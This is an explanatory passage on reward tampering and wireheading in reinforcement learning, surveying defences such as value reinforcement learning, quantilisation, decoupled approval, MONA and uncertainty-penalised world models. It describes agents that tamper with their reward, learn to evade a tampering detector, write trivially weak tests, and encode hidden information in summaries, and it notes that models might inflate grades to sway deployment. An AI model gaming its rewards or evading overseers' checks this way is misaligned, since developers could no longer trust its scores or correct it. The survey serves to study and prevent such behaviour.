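Hibbard accepts that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model. But he replies in the 2013 note that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

This is a good reply when errors have visible effects. A robot with a bad map runs into partitions, and its designers have good reason to improve the map before worrying about delusion boxes. An agent clever enough to fake its own observations has probably already learned to avoid most errors of this kind.

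The reply is weaker when an error does not affect what the agent observes. The model that leaves out the dirt under the cabinet never makes a wrong prediction, so the robot can work for years without any sign of a fault. A planner may also choose plans that look good only because of the model's few errors, and so perform badly even if the model is accurate nearly everywhere else.

It doesn't apply at all to a utility function that refers to the wrong part of an accurate model. The robot that cares about its camera's picture can find every stain and avoid every partition, and it may clean well until it discovers the box. It also doesn't cover ontological crises, which happen because the agent's model has improved.

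## Can an agent learn which of its rewards to distrust?

Hibbard's approach requires designers to specify what the agent should care about. They could instead let the agent infer this from its rewards, treating each one as evidence about the true objective, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Someone who wants to be well has no reason to hold the thermometer under a cold tap. Similarly, a robot that treated its points as evidence might see no use in taping over its lens, but only if it could tell false readings from genuine ones.

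### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that learns its utility function from reward. A principal, such as the robot's supervisor, has the true utility function u\*. The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. The principal looks at that state and issues an inner reward, ř = u\*(s). The agent then receives

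r = d<sub>s</sub>(ř).

Here d<sub>s</sub> is the self-delusion function, which represents any change to the reward before it reaches the agent. Without tampering, it leaves the reward unchanged. If tape over the lens guarantees a full score, d<sub>s</sub> returns 1 for every inner reward. The function works like a delusion box that affects only the reward.

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts what will happen, including the reward r that the agent will receive in each state. C(u) is the prior probability that the utility function u is the principal's. C also implies a forecast of the reward the principal would issue in state s, because C(r | s) is the combined probability of all the utility functions that give s the value r.

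Everitt and Hutter prove that one obvious design makes the same choices as a reward-maximiser. In this design, the agent updates C, its beliefs about the utility function, on each reward it receives and then scores the state by its new beliefs. After a reward of 1, it keeps only the utility functions that give the current state a value of 1, so it values the state at exactly the reward it received.

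Suppose the cleaning robot finds a stack of papers on the floor. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the owner wants them kept, in which case binning them is worth −1, and a one-third chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case binning them is worth 1. Leaving them is worth 0 either way. The robot should leave them, because binning them is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. But if it can also fix its reward at 1, it can bin the papers, receive a 1, and conclude that the owner wanted them gone. (The numbers come from the paper's chess example, in which a program loses the game and fakes a reward that makes losing look like the goal.)

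### Keeping the evidence unbiased

The remedy is to allow only those actions for which the two forecasts agree, so that

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. If the robot bins the papers and leaves its reward alone, both forecasts give a one-third chance of 1 and a two-thirds chance of −1, so the action is allowed. If it also fixes its reward, B forecasts a 1 for certain while C still gives it only a one-third chance. The rule forbids this action.

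The rule removes the incentive to tamper because of how Bayesian updating works. For any allowed action, the agent's possible later beliefs, weighted by the probability of the reward that would lead to each, average out to its present beliefs:

Σ<sub>r</sub> B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The agent therefore can't expect an allowed action to push its beliefs toward a more convenient utility function. The value of an action reduces to

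V(a) = Σ<sub>s,u</sub> B(s | a) C(u) u(s),

which doesn't contain the received reward at all. The robot values binning at −1/3 and leaves the papers. It can still learn, since an actual reward of −1 for binning would tell it that the owner wanted them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing a carton should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

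The designers must supply a prior C that agrees with B wherever nobody has tampered, so the agent must already know roughly what honest rewards look like. However, the designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating C from the agent's predictions in a few states that the designers know to be safe. In a toy world with ten candidate utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. A reward-maximiser in that world always fixed its reward at the maximum, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only honest actions.

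Some tampering can still pass the test. If the robot thought the owner equally likely to want the papers kept or gone, swapping the rewards 1 and −1 would leave both forecasts at 50–50, and the robot would then learn the opposite of what the owner wants. The robot has no incentive to make this swap, and Everitt and Hutter argue that tampering rarely happens without deliberate effort. But an accident or another person could still cause it. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

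### Two worlds with the same rewards

What can an agent learn if nobody tells it which states are safe? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one element to the usual model of reinforcement learning. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how well being there serves the true objective. A corruption function c<sub>s</sub> turns this into the reward the agent receives:

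R̂(s) = c<sub>s</sub>(Ṙ(s)).

The corruption can come from tampering, a faulty sensor or a badly chosen reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Unlike an agent in a delusion box, this robot always knows which state it is in, and only its reward can be false.

Suppose the robot spends each day either cleaning or standing in the shower, in one of two possible worlds.

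| | Reward received in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, the reward for showering is false. In world B it is genuine, and the reward for cleaning is false. An action with true reward x in one world has true reward 1 − x in the other. The robot receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it cleans on a fraction f of days, its average true reward is 0.7f in world A and 1 − 0.7f in world B.

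The robot's regret in a world is how much less it earns on average than the best policy for that world. The best policy averages 0.7 in world A and 1 in world B, so the robot's regret is 0.7(1 − f) in world A and 0.7f in world B. These add up to 0.7 whatever the robot does, so its regret is at least 0.35 in one of the worlds. It can keep its regret to 0.35 in both worlds by tossing a coin each morning.

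The paper's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every world has a mirror image of this kind, and every policy π satisfies

Reg(π) ≥ ½ max<sub>π′</sub> Reg(π′),

where Reg is a policy's regret in the world that suits it least. In other words, no policy can guarantee a regret less than half that of the worst policy. World B seems absurd to us only because we know what showers are for. Cohen's agent could refute one of its two explanations of reward by holding up a piece of paper, but no experiment can tell this robot which world it is in.

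### When corruption is random

An agent therefore needs some assumption about how its rewards go wrong. The easiest case is when they go wrong at random. Two recent papers study this case for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary replace a portion of the rewards with any numbers. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows false reports of the state the agent has moved to. In both papers, the adversary can falsify only a randomly selected set of reports. As long as these are a minority, the agent can in principle find the truth by trying the same action many times.

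*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) makes a similar assumption about language models that learn from right-or-wrong marks. If a grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that answers correctly a fraction p of the time will have a fraction 0.2 + 0.7p of its answers passed, so engineers who know the grader's error rates can work out p. But this assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass, which stops being true once the model learns which wrong answers the grader passes. Repetition doesn't help the robot in the shower either, because the shower gives the same false reward every time.

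For this kind of systematic error, Everitt and colleagues instead limit where corruption can occur. They assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. Even then, a reward-maximiser can do almost as badly as possible, and so can an agent that uses its rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward. Their long-run regret can reach 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that nobody has certified as safe, so with 25 such states it can reach 0.96.

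The agent that uses reward as evidence fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. Once it has tried them all, it settles on the one whose reward seems the best evidence of a high true reward, and in some possible world that state is corrupt. The agent from the 2016 paper can avoid this only to the extent that its prior already describes what uncorrupted rewards look like.

### Reports from other places

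In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for showering only in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive reports about the rewards in other states. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower.

Suppose there are only two places, the office and the shower, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of them produces false reports. In both places, it hears that the office is worth 1 and the shower 0. If either value were wrong, both places would be producing false reports, so both values must be right. Without decoupled feedback, the robot would hear about each place only while standing in it, and either value could be false.

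If the two places gave different reports, the robot would need a third report to decide between them. In general, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets a report on that state from a safe place. Reports from more than 2q places are also enough, because the true reports then outnumber the false ones. If every state meets one of these conditions, the agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

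Stories and careful human evaluations suit this scheme well because they can tell the agent about any state, whatever state it is in. Watching what a person does is less useful because it mostly tells the agent about states within easy reach. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that misperceives a person's actions in one state, wrongly concludes that the person prefers that state, and stays there. They recommend combining several sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

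The scheme works only if errors depend on where the agent is when it hears a report. If everyone in the building wrongly believes that the robot should stand in the shower, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. A delusion box that the agent carries also makes the majority vote fail, because it makes every state corrupt. The 2017 paper lists corruption that the agent can influence as an open problem and gives the delusion box as its example.

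### Settling for a good-enough reward

An agent that can't get independent reports could still avoid chasing the highest reward by using quantilisation, which Everitt and colleagues adapt from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent tries every state, lists those whose reward is at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, of which at most one is corrupt, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of them have a reward of δ or more. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states make the list. The agent then has at least a 31 in 32 chance of picking a genuine one, so its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. A maximiser might have gone straight to the corrupt state. In general, with the best choice of threshold, the regret per step is at most

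1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. Choosing at random helps because the corrupt states tend to be the very ones that a maximiser prefers.

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while the goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table shows averages over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, reward received | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising (δ = 0.8), reward received | Quantilising (δ = 0.8), true reward |
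|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The two agents received similar rewards, but the quantilising agent earned far more true reward when there were several goal tiles. With only one goal tile, it earned much less true reward than the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would give. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

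Quantilisation works only if good options outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues think this may hold for wireheading, which could require a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. But Ring and Orseau's delusion box is available at every step and can run many programs that fake a high reward. An agent that chooses at random among high-scoring plans might well pick one that uses the box.

### Taking one action and asking about another

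*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method. A supervisor considers long-term consequences when rating actions, so the agent only has to find the best-rated action at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to rate the other. The training program then uses the rating to update the policy only for the rated action.

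Suppose the supervisor rates scrubbing 1 and taping over the lens 0, but taping adds 10 to the next rating that arrives. If the robot always asks about the action it is taking, scrubbing scores 1 and taping scores 10, so training strengthens taping. Now suppose the robot chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes, and tapes half the time. The extra 10 points then arrive equally often with either question, adding 5 to each average. Scrubbing averages 6 and taping averages 5, so scrubbing still scores higher.

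The same thing happens in the REINFORCE update. If A(k) is the honest rating of action k and c is the amount that tampering adds, the expected update is proportional to

E[(A(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[A(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update, although it can make individual updates noisier.

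This proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own ratings. For example, the robot might leave the supervisor a note praising tape. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings.

### Tests with movable rewards

They tested the method on *REALab*, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. Ordinary simulators send reward to the agent through a channel it can't touch. REALab instead stores reward as the distance between two blocks in a simulated 3D room, where the agent can push or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies every reading after that. The simulator keeps the true reward separately for evaluation.

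In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then opens a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the agent's feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward-maximiser with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
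| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward-maximiser with a protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the protected channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. But most of the improvement over the ordinary reward-maximiser came from approval itself, because an agent that considers only the current step doesn't go looking for the blocks. The approval agents still threw blocks they came across on the way to an apple, and decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering.

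The supervisor in these tests was also unusually good. It was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it answered questions throughout roughly 100 million steps of training. Human supervisors couldn't rate that many actions, and they would have to judge actions whose results they never saw.

Penalizing an agent for detected tampering, a more obvious remedy, can teach it to evade the detector. The researchers' detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

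### Approval without looking at results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the other half of this method, in which the agent optimises one step at a time. An overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the future, and the agent gets no credit for what happens later. In one test, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the one-step agent did not.

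The researchers also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to write tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code passed. With MONA, it received less reward, but its code did better on tests the model never saw.

The ratings have to come from the overseer's judgement of the plan. In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from the summary, the first model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Reward hacking had returned because the ratings again depended on results. But an agent that relies on the overseer's foresight won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise.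 Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for far more capable future systems and don't recommend it for current ones, because they consider today's risks limited.

MONA also can't prevent a reward hack that takes only one step. If the supervisor sees the robot's work only through its camera, a piece of tape can raise the next rating. Decoupled approval is meant for this case, but it removes only the incentive from training. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they have no effect on its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it.

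## How can a learned model come to favour the agent's objective?

The cleaning robot that planned a route through a new partition had a working camera and an accurate scoring program. Better feedback from a supervisor would not have prevented its mistake, because the fault was in its map. The mistake also came partly from how it chose a route. The robot compared a few hundred routes and took the one with the highest predicted reward, and a route can rank highest either because it is good or because the robot has badly overestimated its reward.

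This selection of errors is one of three ways a learned model can come to favour an agent's objective even when all its inputs are genuine. Engineers can also train the model to help the agent earn reward, rather than only to be accurate. Finally, the agent's own choices can determine which of its beliefs it ever encounters evidence against.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose the robot compares ten plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the robot chooses the plan with the highest estimate, and the largest of ten such errors is about 1.5 on average. So on average it expects about 1.5 and gets 0. With a hundred plans it would expect about 2.5, and with a thousand about 3.2, so searching more plans with the same model makes the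 robot overestimate its chosen plan by more.

In this example the disappointment does no harm, because no other plan was better. Planning can also help when the estimates are poor. If the true values of the ten plans vary as much as the errors do, the plan with the highest estimate has an average estimated value of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. That is half what the robot expected, but more than the 0 it would average by choosing at random.

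The problem is most serious when the model is much less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose five plans stay in familiar rooms, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each has a true reward of 0. Another five go through rooms the robot has rarely seen, where the standard deviation is 2, and each has a true reward of −1. The robot will pick one of the unfamiliar plans about 82% of the time. It looks only for high predicted reward, but most of the high predictions come from large errors.

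*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the harmful case, calling a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment.

### A video game learned from recordings

In a well-known early demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, which the agent has to dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

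The researchers recorded 10,000 games by an agent that moved at random. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. These predictions formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers then trained a small controller to survive in the imitation and tested it in the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that put it out. Neither works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that such policies reach situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

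They then varied a setting called the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each prediction.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imitation. Those controllers hardly needed a clever trick to score well in the imitation, because at a temperature of 0.10 its monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, and almost any policy looks perfect. The bottom rows of the table are better evidence about exploitation. Extra randomness made it harder for the controller to rely on flaws in the model, probably because a trick that depends on one exact prediction fails when the predictions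 vary. The best average score in the real game came at 1.15, where the imitation was harder than the real game. At 1.30 the real average was lower, just above the mark of 750, but scores varied much less from game to game, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe the controller's strategy as less risky.

Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone choosing by those scores would pick 0.10, which is not the best temperature.

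### Short rollouts and ensembles

Errors also accumulate over a plan. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a plan contains no error is 86% for 15 steps, 13% for 200 steps and less than 1% for 500 steps.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, therefore used a learned model only for short rollouts (simulated runs of a few steps), each starting from a situation the agent has really been in. The agent uses the results to train its policy and its estimates of long-term value, so it can still learn tasks that take a thousand steps.

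Their theory at first gave little support to this idea. They proved a guarantee of the form

true return ≥ return in the model − C,

where the return is the total reward with later rewards discounted, and C grows with the model's error and with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Taken literally, the version for short rollouts recommends a length of zero, which means not using the model. The researchers then measured how quickly a model's error grew as the policy changed. With more training data it grew more slowly, and a bound that uses the measured rate can favour rollouts of several steps.

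In tests with simulated robots, their method performed as well on a four-legged robot after 300,000 real steps as a good method without a model did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. The best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15, while rollouts of 200 steps did worse and rollouts of 500 were too inaccurate to learn from. The researchers also checked whether the policy was exploiting the model by comparing the hopping robot's returns in the model with its real returns. The two agreed closely, and for the other robots the model tended to underestimate the real return.

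The method also uses an ensemble, a group of models that start from different random settings and learn from different samples of the same data. Each simulated step uses one model chosen at random, so a policy can't depend on a mistake that only one model makes. Averaging the models has a similar effect. In the example with ten worthless plans, averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45 and the expected disappointment from 1.5 to about 0.7.

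But models that learn from the same recordings share many of their errors. If all the recordings were made before the builders put up the partition, every model in the robot's ensemble will leave the partition out.

### Penalising uncertainty

An agent that keeps acting in the real world will at least encounter its model's mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning removes this safeguard because the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out before deployment. An error that its planner exploits therefore stays in the model.

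Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ max<sub>i</sub> ‖Σ<sub>i</sub>(s, a)‖<sub>F</sub>.

Here r̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in state s. Each model i in the ensemble predicts a range of possible outcomes, and ‖Σ<sub>i</sub>(s, a)‖<sub>F</sub> measures how wide that range is. The formula uses the widest range in the ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

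Suppose the robot predicts 90 points for a route through a storeroom it has rarely visited and 70 for its usual route. If the total uncertainty is 40 for the storeroom route and 5 for the usual one, then with λ = 1 the penalised values are 50 and 65, and the robot takes its usual route. It can still choose an unfamiliar route if the predicted gain is large enough. MOReL, a method from the same year, is stricter because it ends a simulated run whenever the uncertainty passes a threshold.

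Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return never exceeds the true return if the uncertainty measure is at least as large as the model's real error and λ is large enough. The agent may then underestimate a plan's return, but it won't overestimate it. The formula above doesn't have this guarantee, because a model can be wrong even where its estimated uncertainty is low. The robot knows the area around the partition well from earlier shifts, so all its models will predict an open floor with little uncertainty, and the penalty there will be close to zero.

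The formula also penalises real randomness, because even a correct prediction of a coin toss covers a wide range of outcomes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common alternative, penalising disagreement between the models. All of them can assign the same odds to a fair coin, so this measure responds mainly to gaps in the data.

On 11 of 12 standard sets of recordings, the penalised method scored higher on average than the same method without a penalty. The difference was largest on a task that required new behaviour. A simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the recordings came from an agent learning to run straight ahead. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on the new task. The method without the penalty averaged 14, and the penalised one averaged 2,531.

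*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) tested several values of λ, the strength of the penalty, with data from ANYmal D, a real four-legged robot. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high simulated reward by exploiting the model's errors. With λ at 2 or above, the policy was overcautious and stayed too close to familiar states. Intermediate values worked well, but the right range depends on the units of reward and on how well the measure tracks the real error. Designers therefore need to test in the real environment to choose λ, as they did to choose the temperature in the Doom experiment.

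### Repairing the model

A penalty keeps the agent away from the model's errors but leaves them in place. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes a method for correcting them without new recordings. A judge compares two imagined events and picks the more physically realistic one. This doesn't require skill at the task, since a person who couldn't drive a robot through a maze can still see that it shouldn't pass through a wall.

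People comparing trajectories have to judge which is more realistic, not which is more successful. In one example, an agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which agent performed better might choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's error.

For an imagined sequence σ, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its steps. The method assumes that the judge prefers σ<sub>0</sub> to σ<sub>1</sub> with probability

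P(σ<sub>0</sub> ≻ σ<sub>1</sub>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ℓ(σ<sub>0</sub>) − ℓ(σ<sub>1</sub>))</sup>)

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual answers more probable. Each answer that favours the corridor therefore raises the model's probability for walking along it relative to its probability for passing through the wall.

One answer carries little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch in this way, they needed around a million answers to match what a model learns from 1,000 recorded events. RENEW starts from a trained model instead, and its questions are mostly about places where an ensemble's predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of events in simulated mazes that the model predicted correctly, before and after training on 1,600 answers.

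| Maze size | Before repair | Questions about random places | Questions about uncertain places (RENEW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, questions about random places made the model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

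The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true rules of each maze, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people, who make mistakes. The experiments also measured the model's accuracy, not the behaviour of an agent that plans with it. A maze model that is right 97% of the time may still show a gap where there is a wall, and one false gap on the way to the goal is enough to mislead a planner.

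### Accuracy and usefulness

Most engineers train a world model to predict what happens next, and then use it to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that improving a model's predictions doesn't guarantee more reward. In a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a controller using one learned model earned a reward of 176. The researchers then searched for small changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without making its predictions less accurate on test data. The reward fell to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly.

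The altered model made a small error when it mattered. Such an error barely changes the average error over thousands of predictions, but a planner may depend on that one prediction. Conversely, a model can be wrong about places the agent never visits without affecting the agent's behaviour. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

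Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to events close to the best known course of action. The controller then learned from less data, but the method requires someone to know the best course of action in advance.

#### Models that need only get value right

A more radical response is to drop whatever the planner doesn't need. In reinforcement learning, an agent commonly values an action by

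r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)],

which is the immediate reward plus the average value v of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. According to the principle of value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020, two models are interchangeable for a given set of policies and value functions if they always give the same answer in this calculation.

For example, suppose scrubbing a stain removes it half the time, which is worth 10, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, which is worth 0. A model that always predicts a half-removed stain, worth 5, gives the same average value, so the robot loses nothing by using it, even though the predicted outcome never happens. But if the designers later decide that half-removed stains are worth 0, the model will give scrubbing a value of 0, although its real value is still 5.

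MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a similar model. The model learns to predict rewards, eventual results and the moves that MuZero's own search favours. It doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, yet MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games very well without being given the rules.

When a model is trained for value, the target includes the reward the agent actually received, so if the model predicts 90 points for a route that brings 40, training lowers the prediction. But the rest of the target usually includes the agent's own estimate of later rewards, and if that estimate is too high, the error can pass into the model.

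Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, address this problem in TD-MPC2, a robot-control method whose model also learns from reward and value without reconstructing observations. They cite a finding that it overestimates value, and point out that planning can ask the model about actions it has never seen. Their planner makes several estimates of each value and subtracts

0.01 × (average of the estimates) × (standard deviation of the estimates).

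If the estimates average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is 10. The planner also considers only 5 candidate plans, which it improves step by step, whereas the usual planner samples 512, so it consults the model 15 times per action instead of 9,216. Having fewer candidates should leave fewer model errors to select from, although improving a plan against the model is also a way of searching for those errors. The method improved on the policies it started from across 24 simulated control tasks.

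Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box calculates utility from the part of the model that represents the floor. This remedy faces a different problem when the model has to predict only reward. If the cleaning robot's points depend only on its photographs, such a model may represent the picture but not the floor behind the tape. The designers would then have no representation of the floor from which to calculate the robot's utility.

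### When a model may be optimistic

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, go further and train the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. The resulting model is optimistic by design, but they prove that the agent's score doesn't exceed its true return, because the score includes a penalty for the optimism.

Let p(s′ | s, a) be the real probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and q(s′ | s, a) the probability in the learned model. The method replaces each reward r with

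(1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log [p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)] − (1 − γ) log (1 − γ).

The last term is a constant. The middle term is negative whenever the model makes an event more likely than it really is. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any learned model, the total discounted score is no higher than the logarithm of the true expected return. In the ideal case, the model that maximises the score gives each course of events a probability proportional to its real probability times its return, p × R.

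A one-step example shows how the charge works. Suppose an action leads to a return of 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the true average is 2. The best model under this objective gives the return of 3 a probability of (0.5 × 3)/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75. Leaving out the constant and converting the scores back from logarithms gives these predictions:

| Model's probability of the return of 3 | Prediction with ordinary reward | Prediction with the charge for optimism |
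|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 2 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 (best under the joint objective) | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 (certain of success) | 3 | 1.5 |

With ordinary reward, the prediction keeps rising as the model becomes more optimistic, but with the penalty it never exceeds the true value of 2. The model can still overstate the probability of lucky events, but it can't include impossible ones, such as walking through a wall, because an event whose true probability is p = 0 brings an infinite penalty. In a world without chance, the best model is therefore the accurate one.

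Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a 10 × 10 grid where random gusts push the agent to neighbouring squares. Their model learned to predict that the gusts tend to blow toward the goal. The agent learned faster with this model than with a perfect model of the grid, perhaps because it reached the goal more often in simulation and so had more successes to learn from. In a grid with obstacles, they used a model too coarse to represent the walls properly. The agent found its way round the walls with the penalty, but tried to go through one without it.

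A related earlier method omits the logarithm of the reward, and its score can exceed the true return. In a small test, an agent using this method chose a windy state with a slightly higher reward over a calm one. The wind blew the agent away half the time, so it earned less than it would have in the calm state.

The guarantee is hard to keep in practice. Nobody knows p, so a second network has to estimate the ratio p/q by learning to distinguish real events from imagined ones, and the proof holds only if that network is optimal. The penalty also discourages exploration, and it reduced performance on more complex robot tasks, so the researchers trained the policy on ordinary reward and kept only the new way of training the model. This combination can overestimate returns. In one task, the model showed a puck sliding toward the robot's arm before the arm had touched it.

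Even so, the simplified method performed about as well as Janner and colleagues' method on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were also more accurate and more stable. The model still had to produce events that the second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, and the agent kept collecting real data.

Optimistic dynamics are therefore harmless when the agent's score fully subtracts the effect of the optimism. Without that subtraction, they can still be useful if the agent soon tries its plans in the real environment and learns from the results. An agent that learns only from recordings doesn't get that correction, and the correction comes too late for a robot that falls down a staircase because its model was too optimistic about whether it could stop at the top.

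### Evidence the agent never collects

An agent that does act in the world still chooses which parts of it to observe. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen through the corridor or the lobby, and earns 60 points on average by either route. On its first trip through the corridor it happens to earn 40, and on its first trip through the lobby it earns 60. It takes the lobby from then on and never finds out that it has underestimated the corridor. If it had earned 80 on the first corridor trip, it would have taken the corridor again and soon corrected its estimate.

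An agent that acts on its beliefs tends to correct overestimates of the options it chooses, but not underestimates of the options it avoids. The robot's estimate for the lobby becomes accurate, but it still underestimates the corridor, so it wrongly prefers the lobby. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which stops exploring once it estimates that it is safe, is an extreme case.

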